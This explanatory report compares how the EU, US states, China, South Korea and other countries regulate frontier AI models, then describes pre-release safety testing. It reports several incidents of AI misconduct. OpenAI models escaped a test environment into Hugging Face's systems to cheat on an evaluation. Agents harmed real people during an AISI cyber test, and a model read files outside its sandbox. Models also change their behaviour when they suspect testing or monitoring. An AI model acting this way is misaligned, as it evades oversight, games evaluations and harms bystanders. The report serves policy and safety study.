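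Working out what the European Union and the United States require is easier because their basic procedures are so similar. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all of them include a safety framework, risk assessment, risk reduction and some publication of information. It attributes this more to the same companies, researchers and campaign groups taking part everywhere than to European influence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code.

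The EU and the United States therefore seem able to agree on procedure, but such an agreement would leave open how much risk is acceptable. CSIS describes the shared measures as a minimum that the parties could accept. It also notes that voices from the Global South were absent, so countries like Kenya would be joining an arrangement that others designed.

### One model under two thresholds

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

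6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but about a third of California's. Under EU law, the provider must notify the Commission, assess the model for systemic risks and report to the AI Office. SB 53 and RAISE require nothing for this model, even if the company is based in San Francisco and earns billions. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a real model of about this size.

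A model with the same number of parameters would cross the Californian threshold if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens. If it were trained on fewer than about 4 trillion, it would also fall below the European threshold.

CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and around 15 with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's threshold would therefore cover about six times as many models as California's. The true numbers are probably higher, since many leading companies don't publish their training compute. All three models above 10²⁶ come from xAI and OpenAI, and it would be surprising if Google and Anthropic had trained nothing on that scale.

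Legislators like compute thresholds because a provider can calculate the figure before training ends, when there is no complete model to test. But compute is only a rough measure of risk. Better training methods let a company get the same ability from fewer operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent only $6 million on its R1 model, though the experiments leading up to it seem to have cost far more. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. And many models do better with more computing time per question, which doesn't count as training.

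Training compute also doesn't account for anything added on top of the underlying model, such as safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had different safeguards but practically the same training compute.

The measure can also fail by catching models that are no longer especially dangerous. The experts behind the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 providers. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but that it had not committed to doing so.

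Raising the compute threshold would let the AI Office's small staff concentrate on fewer models, but they could more easily miss a small and dangerous one. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security". The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a smaller model and a provider contest the designation of a larger one. An early version of SB 53 would have directed California's attorney general to propose ways to deal with risky smaller developers, but legislators dropped the idea. The European approach is better because regulators use compute to decide which models to examine first and can then correct the result using evidence about capabilities, but it works only if someone has time to gather that evidence.

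### Promises in place of a federal law

Congress could override both state laws, which is called federal pre-emption. The Trump administration wants this so that companies do not have to follow different rules in each state. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered that a task force be set up to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would replace the states' rules.

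Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so an executive order is not enough. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Congress was still at an impasse at the end of September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Providers therefore have to comply with SB 53 now and prepare for RAISE, even though Congress could replace both.

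In August 2026, companies accepted a voluntary framework that lets the US government review frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a more public promise on 29 September, when they signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The signing followed a summer of security incidents, including one in July in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Duball describes the plan as built around independent audits and "robust internal controls". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities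 and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) and to give oversight staff enough power to prevent unauthorised hacking. They also agreed to submit to outside assessments and to have an independent committee at board level review progress reports on their controls.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it came with no means of enforcement, and he continued to oppose federal legislation. On paper it goes further than SB 53 and RAISE in one respect, because it includes the independent checks that legislators in both states had removed. Meta's signature also matters, since Meta has not signed the EU Code. Microsoft and Amazon, which did sign the Code, are not among the six.

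Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the companies for "moving together as one", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) judged the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected the whole approach. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions.

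Defenders of the accord can reasonably reply that companies agreed to it in a day, while Congress has failed for years to pass a law. The accord may also have some indirect legal force, because US consumer law forbids companies to deceive customers about their products, and this ban could cover safety promises. But the record of voluntary promises supports Pascal. Twenty AI companies, including most of the accord's signatories, had already made voluntary safety commitments through the Seoul summit of May 2024. CSIS cites a Project Midas tracker that graded how well leading companies kept those commitments. Anthropic got a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse.

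## Working out what China, South Korea and other countries require

The EU and California decide which frontier models to regulate mainly by how much computing went into training them. China decides by who can use the service. Its rules cover a small model behind a popular chatbot but not a far larger one that a company keeps for its own researchers.

### Filing a chatbot in China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They cover services open to the public in mainland China. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the Measures regulate these services directly, while technical documents supply the practical detail.

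A provider first has to work out whether its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which roughly means that the service could influence what many people think or help them organise. Nearly any open-ended public chatbot qualifies.

A provider that offers its own model then files with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, through a provincial office. A provider that builds an app on a model another company has already filed can instead use a lighter procedure called registration. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed filing and another 105 had registered.

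To file, the provider carries out a security assessment or pays an outside body to do it. It sends the results to the provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and details of its training data. Officials there check the documents and test the service themselves before the CAC's national office makes the final decision. A company cannot launch until the CAC accepts the file, so filing works much like applying for a licence.

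An American provider would probably not get that far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and the Interim Measures let the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

### The questions, samples and pass rates

The security assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory. But according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, so a provider that ignored it would have trouble getting its filing accepted. The standard builds on a technical document from February 2024, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces in English.

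*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, lists 31 risks in five groups. The provider must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them, in every language the service supports.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 50 |
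| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's physical or mental health, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failing in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, counselling or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. It also needs two smaller banks, one of questions that the model should refuse and one of questions that it should answer. Testers then draw random samples from all three:

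| Test | Size of bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Safe answers, judged by software | The same bank | At least 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions to refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

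A model that gives 1,000 answers can therefore pass with 100 bad ones. Only the 90% figure is in the standard's main text. The other numbers come from an appendix of reference methods, so a regulator could accept a different method.

The last row is unusual because neither the EU Code of Practice nor California's SB 53 limits needless refusals. Without such a limit, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. The questions the model is expected to answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot pass with a model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics. The model has to discuss the political system without harming the national image.

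The 90% mark applies to all the risks together, with no separate minimum for each. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes 20 about endangering someone's health, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A chatbot that got all of them wrong would lose only about one percentage point.

The test measures model-generated content, which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. If a model fails, the provider therefore cannot make it pass by filtering the model's answers for Chinese users. The provider has to change the model's training or perhaps its instructions.

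The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, three of the four compulsory risks in the EU Code. Some of these would count as endangering national security, but a provider could pass without a serious test of whether its model can help make a pathogen. China's cybersecurity standards committee published a voluntary framework in September 2025 that does discuss such dangers.

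Before training, the provider samples each source of data and rejects the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The provider must update the question banks monthly and a library of at least 10,000 keywords weekly. It must also repeat its safety assessment after any important change to the model.

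DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, finds it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### Labels and a promised AI law

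Since September 2025, China has also required providers to label what their models generate. A visible label shows users that AI produced the text, picture or recording, and a hidden label in the file's metadata identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and mark any post that has it.

Rules on ethics, agents and human-like AI followed in July 2026, as Zhao describes in *China's new AI rules*. The rules on human-like AI include the ban on virtual partners for minors. A provider has to piece its duties together from all these documents because China still has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the national legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing an official draft. The Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI that calls for stronger risk prevention and supervision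 but creates no detailed duties for companies.

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation") covers a briefing held on 3 November 2026 by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Officials also promised safety standards for AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in the reports of the plan, but said that some described it as among the most comprehensive efforts to deal with AI escaping human control. Such standards could fill the largest gap in the filing system, which does little about a dangerous model before its provider offers it to the public.

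### Taking a Chinese model abroad

China's filing rules protect people in mainland China and don't require a provider to test its model for users in other countries, such as Kenya or France. The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 would apply to models that go abroad, but their main purpose is to keep sensitive technology under Chinese control.

The draft adds 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Companies would need a licence to export a restricted technology and could not export a banned one. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the restricted group could include models with 2 trillion parameters or more, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, and models with certain world-leading capabilities. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state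 media says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the draft bans exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restricts exports of models of any size trained on the less sensitive "important data".

What counts as an export depends on where the model runs. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the distinctions to the state news agency Xinhua, whose reporters were 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. For a bank in Nairobi that wants to use a restricted Chinese model, they would work like this:

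| How the bank gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through the provider's website, app or developer interface | Not an export of the model |
| On a cloud abroad that the Chinese provider owns | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| On the bank's own servers | Export that needs a licence |
| From a new open-weight release | Export, with an automatic licence available |
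| From weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Automatic licences would let companies export almost as soon as they declare what they are sending. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggested that the exemption for online access could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. In July, the authorities had reportedly discussed with companies the stricter option of restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

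Running the model on its own servers is the bank's safest choice for privacy, but it may still be the hardest to license. The bank needs to do this if it wants its customers' data to stay in Kenya. It would also have more freedom to test the model and add safeguards.

Some of the controls could make the world safer. The draft bans exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. It restricts, but does not ban, exports of technology that helps to find software flaws, which defenders also need.

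Public comments closed on 15 November. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires companies to register before exporting any listed technology and to give the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. This requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and applies until the final list takes effect. A social media account linked to state television said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

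### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea, unlike China, has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the industry and sets duties for three types of AI, which the law firm Shin & Kim lists as high-impact, generative and high-performance. Companies must work out which types they offer themselves, though they can ask the government to decide.

The high-performance category is the closest to the EU's general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the law firm Baker Botts, a draft safety notice sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's, and adds criteria based on risk. Providers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

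Companies that offer generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces. High-impact AI means uses that can seriously affect people's lives or rights, such as medical devices and loan decisions. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply. If a bank in Seoul used a frontier model to judge loan applications, the model's provider would have to address its general risks, and the bank would have to address its effects on borrowers.

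Foreign companies are covered if their AI affects users in South Korea, as ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains. The larger ones must appoint a representative in the country to answer the government's questions and handle safety reports. The US International Trade Administration gives the thresholds for the previous year, any one of which is enough:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million);
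- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million);
- an average of a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

When the ministry announced its plans in September 2025, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that they would likely affect both companies.

South Korea's fines are tiny for a large company. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the highest fine at 30 million won, about $21,000. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003% of revenue, a thousandth of the EU's 3% limit. Companies can be fined if they fail to tell users about AI, fail to appoint a representative, refuse an inspection or disobey a corrective order. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. But if ignoring that order costs only $21,000, compliance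 depends largely on how much the company values its reputation and its Korean customers.

The ministry is deferring investigations and fines until at least January 2027, in all but exceptional cases. Before the law took effect, IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* accused the ministry of postponing any real consequences, and quoted official documents that described an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

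The ministry defends the grace period by saying that companies need time to prepare. This is reasonable for start-ups that have never written a safety assessment, but the argument is weaker for OpenAI or Google, which already do similar work for the EU. A grace period for smaller companies only would have met the same need and given Korean officials some practice in enforcing the law against the companies with the most powerful models.

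### Japan, Singapore, India and Brazil

Most governments require less of providers than South Korea does. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act, which imposes no fines, set up a national AI headquarters under the prime minister. Officials can investigate when AI violates people's rights, and give advice. They cannot use the act to order a company to withdraw a model, although privacy, copyright and criminal law still apply.

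Singapore gives companies tools for testing AI instead of imposing duties on them. AI Verify, launched in 2022, helps them check AI systems against common principles, and Project Moonshot, from 2024, lets them run benchmarks and adversarial tests on language models. The government's Starter Kit explains how to test an app for problems such as invented facts, leaks of private data and weakness against hostile prompts. But a 2019 law, which could cover what a chatbot publishes, lets ministers order corrections to false statements online and block sites that refuse.

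In March 2024, India's IT ministry told large platforms to get permission before offering untested AI models to the public, but dropped the demand two weeks later after start-ups and investors objected. The guidelines it published in November 2025 recommend relying on existing laws for now, along with voluntary safeguards and a national database of AI incidents. India has since made labels on realistic AI-generated media compulsory.

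Brazil is closer to the European model. Its Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text would ban a short list of uses, require impact assessments for other high-risk uses and allow fines of up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation. Providers of general-purpose models would have to assess the models' risks before release.

These countries may have chosen voluntary rules partly because binding ones need staff who can check compliance. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information from 24 countries, up to the end of August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation and on verifying what companies do. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The organisation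 is based in Beijing and several Chinese AI companies contributed, so its choice of indicators is open to question. Still, its finding that countries are better at setting up agencies than at testing models is plausible, since even the EU's AI Office has few staff for this work.

### One chatbot in five jurisdictions

The table applies to a hypothetical American company with $5 billion in annual revenue that releases a general chatbot for adults. Training the model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than every compute threshold set so far. The company has signed the EU Code, and the US government allows it to serve all five places.

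| | Approval needed before release? | Who tests? | What must the company publish? | Can the authorities block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No, but it must notify the Commission and report by release | The company and usually outside evaluators; the AI Office can test too | Summary of training material; summary of the safety framework if needed | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
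| California | No | The company | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Not under SB 53, which relies on fines |
| China | Yes, in practice | The company or a body it hires, then officials | The service's limits and basic facts about the model, but not the test results | Yes, including websites run from abroad |
| South Korea | No | The company, which sends its results to the ministry | Notices and labels for users | The ministry can order a suspension |
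| Japan | No | Nobody has to under the AI law | Nothing under the AI law | Not under the AI law |

A company can meet most of these demands together because they don't conflict. One set of tests with separate paperwork, which works for the EU and California, can cover South Korea too. The company can appoint a representative in each place that requires one, and an image can carry both a Chinese label and a Korean one. All of this costs money, which will be a greater burden for a small provider. If the company wants to launch everywhere on the same day, it will probably have to wait until it can launch in China.

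China's rules on political content are much harder to combine with the other requirements. Giving the answers China requires to users worldwide would break no rule in the EU or California, but it would export China's censorship. If the company instead trains the model to discuss Chinese politics frankly, its raw answers may fail the Chinese test, and because China limits refusals, the model can't avoid the problem by declining to answer. The company would probably need to train a separate version for China, despite the expense.

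A Chinese provider could face a different conflict in Europe when the AI Office wants to evaluate its model. If the evaluators can use the provider's online interface, China's draft controls should not prevent the evaluation. But some tests require the weights, such as tests of how easily someone could remove the model's trained refusals. Sending the AI Office unreleased weights of a restricted model might require a Chinese export licence, and a provider that waited for one could miss the office's deadline and risk a fine.

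## Testing a model before release

Providers do most safety testing themselves. They usually list the possible harms first, then test what the model can do without safeguards, then test the safeguards, and finally test the finished product. Outside testers may join at any stage. After testing, the provider decides whether to release the model and publishes its results.

Many providers publish their test results in a system card, a document that also describes a model's abilities, safeguards and known weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. As with the June versions, the two models share the same weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

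### Listing the harms and who might cause them

Testers start with threat models, which describe how a particular kind of person could use the AI model to cause a particular harm. "Biological weapons" is too vague to test, but testers can use "a biology graduate makes a known pathogen with the model's help" to decide what to ask the model and whom to recruit for a trial. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one.

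The provider has to choose how many kinds of harm to test for. If it tests only for catastrophes, it can put its best people on harms that could kill thousands. Testing more broadly would also cover harms that an ordinary user is much more likely to meet, such as bad medical advice or a mishandled conversation about suicide.

Companies' formal safety policies focus on a few threats. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared 12 of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common threats were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Only Cohere's policy listed child sexual exploitation. Nine of the 12 policies state conditions for holding back a release, so a bad result on weapons can stop a launch under a written rule. Companies have other rules for everyday harms such as self-harm, but those rules may not include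 such conditions.

Anthropic tests for everyday harms, and its system card has sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and elections. The card has about two pages on child safety, about three on suicide and self-harm, and 27 on the model's own welfare, meaning whether things can go well or badly for the model itself. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but a regulator worried about teenagers would probably want a different balance.

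### Testing capability with the safeguards off

A filter can hide a dangerous ability, which then reappears when someone bypasses the filter or steals the weights. Testers therefore measure what the model can do without safeguards. Filters are easy to switch off, but refusals are trained into the model itself, so Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards.

The tests can be automated or involve people. Automated tests are cheap, and a provider can give the same questions to its next model and compare the scores. But a model's good score on a written exam doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work with its help. In an uplift trial, one group of people attempts a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the model's help, and another group attempts it without the model. Such a trial is closer to the real risk than an automated test, but it is slow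 and expensive, and the groups are usually small.

Anthropic used both automated and human-run tests for biology. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In cybersecurity, the model had the strongest overall abilities of any Anthropic had released.

Capability tests are often too easy. METR (2026) ran the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but found that this would take more hard tasks. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version scored within the range for the second tier of Anthropic's harmful manipulation scale. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test no longer seemed hard enough to distinguish between strong models. A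 provider with a launch deadline may be tempted to treat an inconclusive result as a pass.

Testers can also underestimate a model's abilities, for example by giving it poor tools or too few attempts. Only seven of the 12 policies that METR compared included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities.

Realistic tests can be dangerous. A cyber test is more informative if the model has internet access, as a real attacker would. During one such test at Britain's AISI in July 2026, AI agents acted against real people who had nothing to do with the task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It was ready to resume most testing by the start of October.

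### Testing the safeguards

Once testers know what the model can do, they switch the safeguards back on and try to bypass them, which is called red-teaming. The provider's main choice is how strict to make the filters.

Suppose 100 conversations in a million are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly stops 1% of the others will block 99 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Most of the people it blocks will be students, doctors, security staff and curious people. A looser filter would block fewer of them but miss more dangerous attempts.

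Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model's cyber abilities had grown, and accepted that its filters would block some harmless work. It reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards still triggered more readily than those of its Claude Opus 5 model. It also let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps defenders but could help attackers too.

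A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, but this doesn't show that none exists. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) stated that every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. But the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which gets around a model's rules in general, had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. It is therefore more useful to publish the time and skill a jailbreak took than a pass or fail. The most common mistake is to stop looking too early. A few experts may search for two weeks, but after release anyone can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

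### Testing the finished product

Most people who use a model aren't trying to break it, so testers also need to know how the product handles ordinary requests, including clumsy, emotional or ambiguous ones.

Testers can test the bare model or the provider's app. Tests of the bare model are relevant to every company that builds on it, such as a bank in Nairobi that adds its own instructions, while tests of the app show what the provider's own customers will experience.

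Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5, and it rarely refused harmless questions about sensitive subjects. In tests on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, the safety instructions used there improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both short and long conversations. The bank would have to write similar instructions itself to get that improvement.

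In the SAFE-Teen study, instructions did not improve the recognition of hinted suicide risk. Good product tests therefore need to include users who hint, change the subject and return to the original one 30 messages later. They also need to cover the languages that customers speak, since Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

The most common mistake is to test only obviously harmful requests. A model may refuse to describe methods of self-harm but still recommend a dangerous dose when a parent asks an innocent question about a child's medicine. Nurses, teachers and helpline staff are more likely than AI engineers to think of such questions.

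### Bringing in outside testers

Outside testers may notice problems that the provider's staff missed, and they have less reason to want the model to pass. The provider has to decide whom to invite, how early, and how much to show them. Inviting testers early leaves time to fix problems, but they see an unfinished model. If they start later, they can test something close to the final product, but a bad result is harder to act on.

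The EU Code of Practice, as written, is fairly demanding about outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary in a 2025 comparison of providers, outside evaluators should get enough time and computing power, information about the model, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission. The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

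METR (2026) examined whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a small number of its own tests. Its main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. Other outside testers also examined the model, and one saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

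Ten business days may be enough to run a known set of tests, but it is not much time to design new ones, investigate an odd result and run everything again.

Outside testers also differ in how freely they can publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. METR staff saw far more for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but could publish less of what they saw.

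| Outside work | What the testers had | Control over what they published |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days with the model, plus information from Anthropic | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's risk report | The internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
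| METR on AI research at Anthropic | Extensive internal information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| Testers of OpenAI's GPT-5 | Up to three weeks with the model | OpenAI had the final say on its system card |
| Testers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to five weeks with the model | Google DeepMind's own experts wrote the reports |

The last two rows come from the Future of Life Institute's comparison. The Institute also noted that Google DeepMind paid its outside testers, whereas METR worked on Mythos 5.1 without payment. Paid testers may worry about losing the next contract. Unpaid testers need donors, may have less time, and still depend on the provider to invite them back. Providers can also exclude government bodies. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic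 reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

### Deciding and publishing

A provider can commit in advance to a test result that would stop the release, or it can weigh all the evidence at the end. A fixed threshold is harder to relax when a competitor has just launched a model. Weighing the evidence at the end works better when tests are flawed, as they often are, but it also makes it easy to find a reason to release the model.

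The decision to release a model is rarely a plain yes or no. Anthropic released one model in two forms and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but still went ahead with the release.

The provider then has to choose how much to publish. Details help customers, regulators and rival researchers check its reasoning, but they can also help attackers and competitors. Anthropic said the redactions to METR's October assessment were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Protecting that information is a legitimate interest, but readers have to trust METR's description of evidence they can't see.

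System cards often make it hard to tell which version of a model, with which safeguards, produced a result. Anthropic avoids this by marking throughout its system card whether it tested Fable or Mythos. A bank buying Fable 5.1 can then see which results apply to that product.

### Why a model can pass and still cause harm

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

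That figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, so it doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result. Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring the effect on behaviour by examining the model's internal workings during the company's own behaviour tests. In 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

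The size of that change could matter a great deal. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it suspects a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its measured refusal rate will be:

(0.96 × 99%) + (0.04 × 90%) = 98.6%

If real users' requests never make the model suspicious, it will refuse only 90% of the dangerous ones and give harmful answers about seven times as often as the test suggested. These refusal rates are invented, but without the real ones nobody can tell whether the 96% is a serious problem. There is some evidence that models react to being watched. The Chinese news site ifeng, in its report on AISI's findings, noted that OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when OpenAI told them about a monitor.

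Awareness can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the July incident at AISI by running simulated versions of the test. They found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was acting against were part of a simulation. Believing that the people were real might not have stopped it, because it often went ahead even when it told the researchers, in answer to a direct question, that real people would come to harm. They found similar results in other companies' models and recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model seems to believe about its surroundings.

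More realistic tests should help, though a provider can't be sure how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model can also change after the test. METR (2026) assessed an early version of Mythos 5.2, and its observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release on 9 November, only ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1. A three-month outside study of version 5.1 would have described a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

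Changes to a model's instructions or filters attract less attention than a new model. A provider can rewrite the instructions in its app or loosen a filter overnight without changing the model's weights, and a business customer can replace the instructions altogether. Since instructions made a clear difference to Mythos 5.1's answers, a test result should apply only to the combination of model, instructions and filters that the testers used. Repeating every test after each edit would be impractical, so a provider could run a short set of tests for the worst harms after every change and the full set for each new model.

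### Public tests, secret tests and auditors

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls for public, standardised testing tools. Taylor helped to establish the American testing centre and now runs an AI company. Public tools would let anyone repeat a provider's tests and compare models on equal terms. Their weakness is contamination, which means that a model can score well because the test questions were in its training data.

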